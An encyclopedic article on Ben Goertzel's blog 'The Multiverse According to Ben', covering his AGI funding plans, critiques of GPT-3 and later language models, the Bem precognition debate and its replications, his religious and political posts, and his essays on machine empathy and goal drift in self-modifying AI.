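# The Multiverse According to Ben: Ben Goertzel's Blog on Artificial General Intelligence and the Singularity

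## The blog, its author and the years it ran

*The Multiverse According to Ben* is the personal blog of Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur who trained as a mathematician. He has kept it since 2005, mostly on Blogspot, Google's free blogging service. Its main subject is how to build a machine that thinks as broadly as a person does, and what might follow if somebody did. He also wrote about quantum physics, psychic phenomena, religion, politics, music and guinea pigs. In a post from October 2010, he disputes the claim that advanced AI will very probably end humanity unless its builders have something like a proof of safety. People still argue over that post, and Liron Shapira's *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, the page for a debate some fifteen years later, links to it.

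Goertzel writes for readers who already know the vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and reason across many domains, as people do, unlike a chess program that can only play chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits Goertzel with popularising the term, at the suggestion of DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, through a book of the same name. IBM dates the book to 2007, but Goertzel's own site lists Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* under 2005. The Singularity is a predicted period in which machines smarter than people change the world faster than people can follow. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Goertzel was calling himself a transhumanist on the blog by November 2005.

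The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit that studied risks from advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel was once its director of research, as mentioned in the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed to act reliably well towards people. In December 2005, Goertzel joked that the ultimate Friendly AI might be a superintelligent guinea pig, since he had never seen a guinea pig do anything mean. LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI risk that grew up around the essays of the Institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky, started after the blog.

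### Goertzel before the blog

Goertzel was nearly forty when the blog began and had already worked at one large AI company. According to a short biography for *Currents 072*, a 2022 episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he was born in Brazil to American parents. His curriculum vitae lists a mathematics degree in 1985 and a doctorate from Temple University in Philadelphia in 1989. His thesis was on global optimization, the problem of finding the best solution overall when a search tends to get stuck on the best one nearby. He then taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science in Las Vegas, New Zealand, Western Australia and New York. During those years he published four books on mind and complexity, starting with *The Structure of Intelligence* in 1993.

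In 1997 Goertzel became chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company that first traded as Intelligenesis. It sold software that predicted markets from news text, sorted documents and recommended websites, and also did research on general intelligence. He managed more than eighty scientists and engineers there and helped raise $21 million. That job ended in 2001, and the same year he founded Novamente, a much smaller firm near Washington. The company earned its income from software contracts with businesses and government agencies, which Goertzel hoped would pay for work on his AGI design, also called Novamente. Biomind followed in 2002, applying machine learning to genetic data for customers that included the US National Institutes of Health.

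In a post of 2 December 2005, Goertzel wrote that he had spent the day explaining Biomind's methods to medical researchers, without much success, and that a few weeks earlier some potential investors in Novamente had gone away without making a serious offer. He wanted to be thinking about how a young AGI would learn, but he was selling gene analysis "to pay the bills and send the kids to college". When the blog began, Goertzel had what he considered a finished design and very little money to build it with.

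### The first and last posts

Goertzel's own site dates the blog only as "since 2005". The earliest post found is *"Conversations" with ALICE*, of 29 April 2005. ALICE was a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for computer conversation, three times. Goertzel chatted with it for a few minutes to get material for a book, printed the results, and concluded that such programs manipulate the surface of language without understanding its meaning. The post has no greeting to new readers or mention of starting a blog, which weakly suggests that there were earlier posts, though many bloggers skip introductions. It is safest to say that the blog began in the first four months of 2005.

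The latest known post is *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI*, dated 31 July 2020. In it, Goertzel complains that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had recently released, doesn't know what it is talking about, which is close to his complaint about ALICE. He had better evidence by then. For instance, GPT-3 could write a line of code to reverse any list of numbers, yet got the order wrong when a user gave it an actual list to reverse. He also conceded a good deal that he had never conceded to ALICE, including that GPT-3 was learning something about arithmetic and not just repeating sums from its training text. The post has no farewell, and it is uncertain whether Goertzel used the blog again after that summer, so this may not have been his last post.

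The available evidence doesn't allow a count of posts per year, but Goertzel clearly posted at uneven intervals. He published six posts between 22 October and 8 December 2005, two of them on the same Saturday. In 2010 he published two on 23 November and then nothing until *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* on 29 December. He worked out the ideas in that post during a long drive home from a snowbound New York. In July 2020 he published two posts, one at the start of the month and one at the end.

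For the first few years the posts had a second address, goertzel.org/blog. Goertzel linked to a July 2005 post there, and the site also has *On Becoming a Neuron*, an October 2007 post describing how he had come to rely on task lists and Google Calendar for much of his memory. An old link to the blog may therefore lead to either site.

### What went where

On 29 November 2005, Goertzel tried to split his writing between two blogs. He announced a second one, *Post-Interesting*, and invited friends to contribute. He planned to keep the Multiverse blog for his own experience and opinions and to make Post-Interesting more like a magazine, with reviews, links and compact summaries of scientific or philosophical ideas. He started it with three posts and admitted that he hardly had time for even one blog.

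Goertzel departed from this division almost at once. On 8 December he posted *A General Theory of the Development of Forms* on the Multiverse blog, outlining a long research project on how patterns develop in growing minds, in embryos and in the early universe. He thought that formal language theory, the mathematics of grammars, might apply to all three. The post contains little personal material apart from his remark that he needed "a new conceptual obsession" now that the Novamente design was more or less complete.

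Goertzel also published elsewhere. His website had a page of *Essays* from 2005 to 2007, ranging from journalism to what he called "poetic wild-ass speculations". The page promised more, but he seems to have dropped the plan, and by his own account he stopped maintaining the essay pages in mid-2009. From 2009 many of his nontechnical pieces went to H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication, and he used the blog to follow up on them. In autumn 2010, for example, he wrote about experiments on precognition for the magazine, and a few weeks later he answered a statistical critique of them on the blog. A scrapbook on Blogspot, apparently also his, includes *arguments with thoughtless anti-transhumanists*, which preserves parts of an online quarrel that the writer thought he had joined "uselessly".

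Goertzel had reserved the blog for personal matters in 2005, but by 2011 its purpose had nearly reversed. In *New goertzel.org site!*, he told readers that he would now post brief news about his family, projects and talks on his website, and that the Blogspot blog would remain the place for his "half-baked ideas". The notice is undated, but Goertzel, who was born in December 1966, gives his age in it as 44 and mentions a son home for the summer after graduating from college, which points to the middle of 2011.

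"Half-baked" is partly modesty. Goertzel has written on his site's research page that some fairly technical results ended up as blog posts because sketching a post is quicker than writing a paper, and that he never published most of his research of the last couple of decades. For some of that work, a post may be the only public record. He was usually frank about how well established this work was. When Goertzel (2008) presented a paper on the blog about whether a mind that rewrites itself will keep its original goals, he warned readers not to be fooled by the equations, because he had proved nothing.

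The post of 4 July 2020 argues in fifteen numbered steps that a growing mind may be better off with values that clash. If a mind with limited computing power pursues several goals at once and keeps gaining new ones, the easiest way for it to reach consistent values may be to hold inconsistent ones for a while, because the new goals can carry information about how to reconcile the old ones. Goertzel compares this to chess, where a player who counts captured pieces too early does worse than one who keeps options open. He says it would take several doctoral theses to turn his sketch into a decent theory, which seems about right.

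In March 2016 Goertzel opened Eurycosm (from a Greek prefix meaning "wide"), a separate blog for his most speculative thinking about mind, physics and psychic phenomena. He intended to turn it into a book, as he had with *A Cosmist Manifesto*, a blog on transhumanist philosophy that he started in 2010 and published as a book within the year.

### The later ventures and the newsletter

In 2006 Goertzel organised a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. From 2008 it became a yearly research conference for people who wanted to build general intelligence, at a time when most of the field worked on narrow tasks. In 2008 he also launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. He was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which developed the humanoid robot Sophia, and in 2017 became chief executive of SingularityNET, which runs a decentralised marketplace for AI services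 on a blockchain. He also chairs Humanity+, a transhumanist nonprofit, though his curriculum vitae gives no start year for that role.

| Year | Work | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Founds Novamente, then Biomind | Books, and essays on goertzel.org |
| 2005 | Running both companies | *The Multiverse According to Ben*, by April; Post-Interesting, November |
| 2006 | First AGI workshop | |
| 2008 | OpenCog; first full AGI conference | |
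| 2009 | | H+ Magazine |
| 2010 | Co-chairs a Humanity+ conference at Caltech | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, blog and book |
| 2011 | Hands over as chief executive of Novamente and Biomind, stays as chairman | News moves to goertzel.org (probable date) |
| 2014 | Chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, until 2019 | |
| 2016 | | Eurycosm, March |
| 2017 | SingularityNET | |
| 2020 | Moves from Hong Kong to an island near Seattle | Last known Multiverse post, 31 July |
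| 2022 | | Eurykosmotron, by October |

Eurykosmotron, the last entry, is a newsletter on the publishing service Substack. The earliest post in its archive, from 19 October 2022, calls for a political movement to prepare for the Singularity. Eleven more had appeared by 1 October 2025, or about four a year if the list is complete. The subjects would be familiar to readers of the older blog. The newsletter's one-line description, which Roman Leventov displays in recommending it on his own Substack site, includes AGI, "frontier science", "maniacal metaphysics" and "psi and psychedelics".

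Goertzel doesn't seem to have declared the old blog closed. In May 2026 his website still listed both *The Multiverse According to Ben* and his Substack newsletter, Eurykosmotron, but the newsletter looks like the blog's successor. Its first known post came more than two years after the last known one on Blogspot, and Goertzel now uses it for the kind of piece he used to write for the blog. He assessed GPT-3 on the blog in 2020 and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in the newsletter in January 2023. He asked whether ChatGPT was real progress towards human-level AGI and answered "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". Any Blogspot post from 2021 or later would make the handover less clear-cut but wouldn't change the general picture. The newsletter was still running in the winter or spring of 2026, when Goertzel used a post titled *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* to recruit people and capital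 for a new AGI venture.

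## What the blog covered: AGI plans, parapsychology, religion and politics

Much of the blog concerns the AGI that Goertzel wanted to build but could not fund. In *More Venting about Scientific Narrowmindedness and Superintelligent Guinea Pigs*, the post of 2 December 2005 about Biomind and the departed investors, he forecast that a small, brilliant software team with a good design could build an AGI in three to eight years. He thought that there were only complex paths to AGI, Novamente among them, and that the little money available went to people who told investors there was a simple one. He also wrote that Novamente was ten to a hundred times subtler than the gene analysis that had just baffled the medical researchers, and that nobody else, including his own staff, had appreciated most of that subtlety. An investor could reasonably have taken this as a reason not to fund it. Goertzel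 joked that he might end in "Babbagedom", after Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century and never finished building it.

### The $25 million toddler

Five years later, *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* (10 October 2010) was mostly a budget for the project. Hostile comments on it led to Goertzel's better-known post later that month. He and his co-authors had just finished a 900-page book on CogPrime, OpenCog's cognitive design. He wanted to fund an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world that could respond sensibly when somebody asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Researchers would then teach it, study it and use it as the starting point for further work.

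Goertzel wanted ten AI programmers, five more for infrastructure, five for robotics and five for the virtual world. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and a "Minister of Information" to look after the documentation brought the team to 30. He, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager made 33. At an average of $130,000 a year each, including overheads, the team would cost $4.29 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, making $25 million over five years. Outside the US, he thought $13 million would be enough, or $10 million with more local hiring. He conceded that the toddler might take three years, or seven or eight.

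The budget leaves only about $700,000 a year for computers and office space. Goertzel was betting that the right design needed clever people and fairly little computing power, nearly the opposite of the approach that later worked for OpenAI.

His actual resources in 2010 were much smaller. He expected funding for a handful of people for two years, some graduate students at Xiamen University in China were applying OpenCog to robots, and Novamente paid for parts of OpenCog with income from client work. He estimated that perhaps 40% of CogPrime was finished, and warned that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of the function. He hoped an "AGI Sputnik", a startling demonstration, would attract serious money, but he also needed serious money to build it.

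There is no sign that anyone put up the $25 million or the $10 million, though OpenCog's finances after 2010 are hard to trace. The 2005 forecast expired in 2013 and the slowest version of the 2010 schedule in 2018, and nobody had built a human-level machine by then. A toddler-level machine doesn't seem to have appeared either. In July 2020 Goertzel still described his OpenCog work as "proto-AGI". The result he cited that month, in *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI*, was a prototype that used an existing language model to help a program learn grammar rules, and he said it didn't get anyone to AGI.

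Goertzel defends his forecast by saying that its condition was never met. In the debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* in 2026, Goertzel recalled giving a talk called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and said that humanity hadn't tried. The defence is fair to a point, since the forecast assumed a funded team. But without that funding the forecast hasn't been tested, and after two decades CogPrime is about as unproven as it was when he estimated its cost.

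### What he made of language models

The money eventually came, but for a different kind of system. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences such as text very well, and OpenAI built larger and larger versions of it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Goertzel objected in 2020 that making the models larger couldn't give them what he called symbol grounding, the ability to connect a general idea to its particular cases.

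Goertzel's best evidence was GPT-3's arithmetic, which was reliable on two-digit sums but right only about 20% of the time on four- and five-digit ones. People get nearly all long sums right or nearly all wrong, depending on whether they have learned how to add. GPT-3's score in between suggested to Goertzel that it was interpolating among examples and had never found the rule. It also did better when large numbers were written with commas, which would be odd if it understood what a number is. He added that performance had risen linearly while the number of parameters grew exponentially, and concluded that the approach was a "dead end" for AGI.

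This still describes GPT-3 well, but it has done badly as a forecast. Goertzel had written that AGI would require systems that understood what their own code did in specific cases and could do mathematics far beyond the examples they had seen. As of late 2026, the strongest models prove conjectures that had been open for decades, often with a version of the proof that a computer can check, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

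Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, called language models "closed-scope" systems. He argued that they look general because the internet contains examples of so many tasks, but that they can't go far outside that set, whereas people keep inventing tasks that nobody could have imagined a century earlier. He still held that incrementally improving these models was not a viable route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing. But he had softened somewhat, and now thought they could be a significant part of such a route. He also conceded that a somewhat better-grounded model might come quite close to human-level AGI if the test was doing the jobs people do for pay.

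Goertzel counted hybrids as language models so long as the language model was in charge, so he would struggle to defend his view by saying that today's systems, which run code and use proof checkers, aren't pure language models. He could instead say that the internet is full of theorem proving, even when the particular theorem is new. But if the closed scope includes original mathematics, it is broader than "closed" suggests.

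In his October 2024 newsletter, Goertzel called OpenAI's new reasoning model o1 "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI", and the next day he published a coding example titled "GPT o1 Does Not Know What It's Doing". In 2026 he told Shapira that language models lack common sense, self-understanding, creativity and several kinds of memory. His most specific complaint was that they don't keep learning while in use. Developers freeze a model after training it, because further training tends to wipe out what it already knows, while a brain learns and thinks at the same time. This objection is much stronger than the one about arithmetic, because a model could score better on hard problems and still have this limitation. Goertzel would use a language model as a "knowledge oracle" plugged into some other system that does the main thinking.

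Goertzel's predicted dates for AGI have changed less than his reasons for them. SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023) gave an estimate of three to seven years, nearly the same wait as in 2005. In 2026 he told Shapira that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's old date of 2029 still looked about right, give or take a few years. In the 2010 budget post he had complained about that date, because investors who believed in it wouldn't start worrying until around 2025.

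### Psychokinesis and precognition

Goertzel treated psychic phenomena, or "psi", as an open scientific question with good evidence for it. *Quantum Erasers, Psychokinesis and Time Travel* (2005) starts from an experiment in which a later measurement on one particle of a pair seems to change how its partner behaved earlier. Physicists can't use this to send a message into the past, because each result looks random until someone compares the two records. Goertzel reasoned that if people could nudge random events by concentrating, the results would no longer be quite random, and someone near another star could signal home faster than light by biasing the spin of one particle in a pair. The signal would carry information very slowly, but he supposed that future AIs could amplify it.

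The argument rests on the claim that trained people can make electrons spin the way they want about 51% of the time. Goertzel was right that this would be statistically significant over tens of thousands of trials. With 40,000 trials, chance alone typically moves the score a quarter of a percentage point from 50%, so a score of 51% would be four times the typical deviation. But a slight equipment fault or reporting only the good runs could also produce one extra hit in a hundred, and Goertzel doesn't consider either possibility in the post.

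In November 2010 Goertzel had a stronger case to defend, a set of nine experiments by Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University. Bem had tested more than a thousand participants to see whether future events affect people's behaviour now. In the best-known experiment, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time. Bem reported significant results in eight of the nine experiments. *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, by Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, made three main criticisms, and Goertzel answered each in *The Psi Debate Continues*.

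They objected that Bem had explored his data but reported the results as if he had been testing a prediction. He had shown people several kinds of picture, and only the erotic ones gave a result. If the frightening ones had worked instead, he could have offered a different explanation. Goertzel replied that scientists ordinarily work this way, which concedes the objection. He added that it would take a huge number of unpublished failures to explain away all the positive psi experiments on record, but a researcher who tries enough analyses on one set of data can get a positive result without hiding any experiments.

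Wagenmakers and colleagues also accused Bem of confusing the probability of his data, if precognition doesn't exist, with the probability that precognition doesn't exist, given his data. Getting from one to the other requires a starting estimate of how likely precognition is, and theirs was one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Evidence favouring precognition by 19 to 1 would raise that only to about 19 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Goertzel called this "pretty silly", since a believer could just as well start from a high estimate based on earlier psi studies. He had a point about the word "fallacy", which makes a disagreement over starting estimates sound like a blunder. But he didn't address their reasons for the low number. One was that casinos stay in business, although by their calculation a roulette player with Bem's hit rate, starting with 100 euros and betting ten at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of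 reaching a million before going broke.

Goertzel took the remaining criticism most seriously. Wagenmakers and colleagues had reanalysed Bem's results with a Bayesian test, which measures how much more likely the data are if precognition exists than if it doesn't. Of ten results, one substantially supported precognition, three substantially supported chance, and six were too weak to count either way. Goertzel admitted that he hadn't studied the statistics closely enough to judge the test. His summary of the critique, that the results were positive but the sample was too small, left out the three results that favoured chance.

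He hoped a statistician friendly to psi, such as Jessica Utts, would reply, and she did. Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, pointed out that the Bayesian test assumed psi would have absurdly large effects if it were real, with a 57% chance of effects bigger than almost anything in psychology. With a more modest assumption, the nine experiments together favoured psi by 13,669 to 1. *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, the critics' answer, defended the original analysis. It seems reasonable to question the assumed effects, but no choice of assumption can make up for testing data that somebody has already searched for patterns.

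Both sides agreed that more data would settle the dispute. Goertzel wrote that if the same experiments kept giving the same results, the sample would eventually be big enough to pass the stricter test. Wagenmakers and colleagues estimated that this would take about 2,000 participants, in a study with every choice fixed in advance.

Early replications didn't settle the argument. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) repeated Bem's memory experiment three times, with 150 people in all, and found no effect. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and argued for precognition. The picture-guessing experiment has since been repeated on a much larger scale. For *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023), 15 believers and 14 sceptics agreed on the design before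 ten laboratories ran it. The plan called for at least 2,102 participants, almost exactly the number the critics had asked for. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure online with 26,483 people.

| Study | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem's original | 1,560 | 53.1% |
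| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

In the largest of these studies, an effect of Bem's size would have been nearly thirty standard errors above chance. The only anomaly was in study 2, where people guessed slightly worse than chance (p = 0.013), as they had in study 1. This is the opposite of the effect Bem reported, and it disappeared in study 3. An outside auditor also found errors in the 2023 paper, which the team listed in a published correction, but the later studies had the same result on precognition. By the standard Goertzel set in 2010, Bem's experiment failed.

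Goertzel was also wrong to claim that the critics' rules would make psi research too cumbersome and expensive to do. Both replication teams followed stricter rules. He was right that Bem's methods were normal for psychology. The critics agreed, and that was what alarmed them. Kekecs and colleagues say the dispute had a defining influence on the reforms that psychology has since adopted.

### Religion, Nauru and the best possible society

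Goertzel first approached religion by asking what it does for the believer. *Reality and Religion*, of 16 November 2005, answers questions from Bob McCue, a former Mormon who had asked whether probability could justify religious belief. Goertzel had never been religious, but his former wife was a Zen Buddhist. He thought she cared about the probability that practising would make her feel better than not practising, and hardly at all about whether the teachings were true. He reasoned that people have several goals, and that for believers inner satisfaction matters more than accuracy.

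He then argued that religion is bad for the species even where it is good for the individual, because it impedes science, which offers the most satisfaction in the long run. He made an uncomfortable exception for people who would never contribute to science anyway. A paragraph later, he granted that science also makes extinction more likely and that nobody can calculate which effect is larger. If that is right, his argument supports only the claim that humanity would be taking a bigger gamble without religion, not that it would be better off.

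By November 2010 Goertzel wanted religion and science to work together. *The Turing Church, Religion 2.0, and the Mystery of Consciousness* contains his notes for a talk at an online workshop on transhumanist spirituality. He said that people tie themselves in "knots" of fear and self-contradiction, a term he took from the psychologist Stanislav Grof, and that this becomes dangerous when people whose motives evolved on the savannah are about to build superhuman AI. In his view, religion loosens the knots by taking people beyond the self, and science by making them give up ideas that don't fit the evidence. He suggested consciousness as a subject the two could work on together. He didn't say how they would settle a disagreement, which is the hard part because people who rely on meditation and people who rely on measurement differ on what counts as evidence.

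Some of the political posts were more casual. In *Let's Turn Nauru Into Transtopia*, posted on 13 October 2010, Goertzel suggested that 15,000 transhumanists move to Nauru, a poor Pacific island with fewer than 15,000 people, and become the majority within five years. He called this a win for everybody because it would bring the Nauruans jobs, but he didn't mention that they would lose control of their country.

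*Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, from that December, is a more careful piece. At 19 Goertzel had written a manifesto for a world of small city-states, each free to run itself. New groups would get land through a computer-managed queue. A weak central government would stop city-states from invading each other or imprisoning their citizens, and would collect a low tax to pay for the police. In 2010 it occurred to him that such a "meta-society" might be the best one possible, given unlimited land and resources.

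His model was AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that this is optimal in a precise sense, but AIXI needs infinite computing power. A cut-down version considers only programs below a set length and running time. Goertzel liked that AIXI is more a recipe for searching through designs for a mind than a design itself.

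The meta-society does the same with societies. If some other system were much better, people would notice and set up their city-states to copy it, so no system could stay much better than the meta-society for long.

The analogy is good up to this point, but the proof doesn't carry over. AIXI maximises a single number, while people disagree about what makes a society better, and Goertzel's argument leaves open whose opinion counts. AIXI also examines every option, whereas the meta-society relies on citizens finding out about better places and being able to leave. Goertzel saw this gap. He imagined a city-state that tells its people nothing about the outside world and revokes the citizenship of anyone who crosses the border, and he had no solution. Abundance also doesn't solve the problem that some systems work only if everybody is in them. A world in which no child grows up brainwashed may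 well be better than the meta-society, but city-states can't copy it one at a time, because any of them can opt out. Goertzel said that there were "plenty of loopholes" to close before he had a proof, and this one looks too big to close.

### The manner of writing

Goertzel seems to have written most of these posts quickly and published them without revising them. One sentence in *A General Theory of the Development of Forms* stops halfway. In a post from October 2005, he reasons that recognising a pattern and being conscious are the same thing, then adds three question marks in brackets. He writes "AAARRRGGHHH!!!" in frustration, and breaks off his complaint about investors because he has promised Scheherazade he'll play with her guinea pigs. He ends the reply on religion by recommending an episode of *South Park* about Mormons.

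He also proposed schemes that he had no time to carry out. After publishers turned down some of his work unread in 2005, he suggested giving everyone with a doctorate a yearly allotment of points to award to each other's papers, but said somebody else would have to set it up. He said much the same about the study of consciousness, and he postponed the proof about the meta-society.

The habits lasted as long as the blog did. *Eternal Childhood of the Post-Singularity Mind* (25 November 2020), which came after the GPT-3 post, compares life after the Singularity to children's play. Its first sentence lists Goertzel's four children, one grandchild and a daughter due in February.

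## The Singularity Institute years and the posts on AI ethics

### What the title amounted to

Goertzel was Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for part of the time he was writing the blog. According to his October 2010 post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he directed only OpenCog, and other people directed the rest of the institute's research. The institute and Novamente had provided OpenCog's seed money in 2008, and he took the title while the institute was helping to fund the project. He and the others sometimes talked about working more closely together but never did, which he thought was normal for a small organisation.

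The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update*, a newsletter from its executive director, Tyler Emerson, fits this account. It announced OpenCog as a long-term initiative that the institute was sponsoring and Goertzel was leading, and it mentioned no other research under him. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated profile, describes a larger role in which he is "responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division". That may have been the official job description, but Goertzel remembers a much smaller job.

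The funding was small too. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the institute began paying for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, in January 2008. Novamente contributed staff and other resources. The Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reported that Google paid eleven students that summer to work on OpenCog and the related OpenBiomind. Two years later, Goertzel budgeted for a team of 33.

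The institute also discussed in its newsletter whether an AGI project should be open source. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was about to argue at a conference that a broad community could oversee such work better than a small, insular team. The institute saw "obvious risks" in openness as the system became more intelligent, but expected early versions of OpenCog to fall far short of AGI. So in 2008 it was paying people to write AGI software without a proof of safety, apparently because it thought the software was still too weak to be dangerous.

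The start and end dates of Goertzel's title are uncertain. The newsletter of 28 February 2008 does not present the title as new, so he probably had it by the start of that year. A profile on the University of Maryland, Baltimore County's Ebiquity site, written between the AGI conferences of 2008 and 2009, still gives him the title. After Michael Vassar succeeded Emerson, the institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title "after a bit of delay". He had done so by 29 October 2010, when he described himself as an adviser. A Brain Preservation Foundation biography written after the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute still lists him as an adviser.

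In his posts on AI ethics from these years, Goertzel gives his own views rather than the institute's. In the 2008 post on empathy he mentions his work on Novamente and OpenCog but not the institute, and in March 2010 he argues against a proposal by Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. The institute had a separate blog for its news. In *OpenCog Planet Blog, GSoC post, new lists, daily reports to opencog-dev* (2008), a message to OpenCog's developers, David Hart mentioned that Goertzel had asked him to write something for that blog.

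### Empathy and ethical memory

In the empathy post, Goertzel complained that AI researchers had worked on planning, problem solving and language but had almost ignored the social side of intelligence. He thought once somebody solved artificial empathy, the rest of general AI would soon follow. He attributed love and anger to human evolution and didn't expect machines to feel them. But he thought any mind coping with a complicated world in real time would need something like emotion, meaning a response of the whole system to a situation.

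Goertzel divided empathy into inference and simulation. Inference means working out what someone must be feeling from cues and general knowledge about people. Simulation means feeling it too. He compared this to running Windows on a virtual machine inside Linux, because people use the brain systems behind their own feelings to run a copy of someone else's. He cited findings that people's pupils shrink when they see a sad person, and that people feel pain when they see a needle pierce someone else. He thought mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing, were probably involved.

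AI researchers had made some progress on inference. Selmer Bringsjord's team at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had built a character in the virtual world Second Life that worked out what other characters were aware of and used that to predict their behaviour. The character didn't share anyone's feelings, and hardly anybody was trying to build a machine that would. Goertzel predicted that simulated empathy would become a research field within a decade. He suggested that empathy could help AIs keep valuing people's existence and happiness after becoming much smarter than people.

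Inference and simulation could each make up for a weakness in the other. A machine that could only infer feelings might understand people perfectly and not care about them, like a good confidence trickster, while one that could only simulate feelings would often get them wrong, especially in people unlike itself. But Goertzel's comparison with a virtual machine weakens his argument. Windows can crash on a virtual machine without crashing Linux, and an AI might likewise simulate a person's misery without minding it. Its designers would have to connect the simulated feelings to its goals, and Goertzel doesn't explain how.

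Goertzel made empathy part of a larger scheme in *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy (from my Yale talk...)*, posted on 9 September 2009. The post came from a talk he had given at Yale University earlier that year, in which he matched five kinds of memory to five kinds of ethical knowledge.

| Memory | Ethical knowledge |
|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past |
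| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Sharing other people's feelings by mirroring their bodily responses |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoned moral judgement |
| Procedural (skills) | Habits of doing right, even without knowing the reasons |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing when ethics matters |

Goertzel said that an ethically mature person should balance all five. He was extending a 2008 paper in which he and Stephan Bugaj had combined Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of logical moral judgement with Carol Gilligan's theory of empathic judgement. Designers can use the scheme to check an AGI for gaps, since one that had only written rules would lack four of the five. The scheme is less useful when the five conflict. A robot nurse vaccinating a child would mirror the child's pain and also know that the injection was worth it, and the notes don't include a method for deciding between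 the two.

### Goals that survive rewriting

An AI could also start with good values and lose them. Goertzel used "goal drift" to mean a system's gradual, unintended loss of its original goals through changes to its own code. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (30 August 2008), he introduced a speculative paper on the problem.

The paper's main idea is to treat self-modification as a function that takes the system's current goals and returns its next ones. Mathematicians already study repeatedly applied functions, including ones picked at random, and Goertzel hoped to use their results. Because a system's goals can include keeping those same goals, he represented them with hypersets, which are sets that can contain themselves.

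Suppose, to take an invented case, that each rewrite moves a system's goals one unit further from where they began, but that the system first corrects a tenth of the distance already built up. If *d*<sub>*n*</sub> is the distance after *n* rewrites, then

*d*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.9*d*<sub>*n*</sub> + 1.

If the distance starts at zero, it never exceeds 10. Without the correction, it could reach 1,000 after 1,000 rewrites. It is hard to find out whether a real AI would correct itself like this. Goertzel thought it plausible that some goals people care about would survive, but said it was unresolved how severe the problem would be in practice.

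Nick Tarleton, commenting on the post, doubted that an AI needed a special goal of protecting its goals, because the best way to achieve something is nearly always to keep wanting it. An AI that wants to be helpful already has a reason to stay that way, and an extra goal would compete with helpfulness for resources. In the rare case where giving up the goal would achieve it better, Tarleton asked why the AI should keep it. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI will abandon its goals on purpose. It is a weaker answer to Goertzel's main concern, which was accidents, because an AI can only guard against side effects it foresees.

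Goertzel didn't think all drift was bad. Three days earlier, in *Playing Around with the Logic of Play*, he had suggested that a mind facing a very difficult goal makes up an easier one that resembles it, as chess resembles military strategy. The easier goal can remain after the original is gone, and play can change the mind's highest goals. He thought organisms that value growth should welcome this. Perhaps he considered it safe in people and puppies but not in a superintelligence, though he didn't say so in either post.

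In a March 2010 post, Goertzel (2010) suggested that it shouldn't be so hard to prove that an AI would keep its goals if part of its structure stayed fixed while it rewrote the rest. By October he had a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed too much computing power to be practical.

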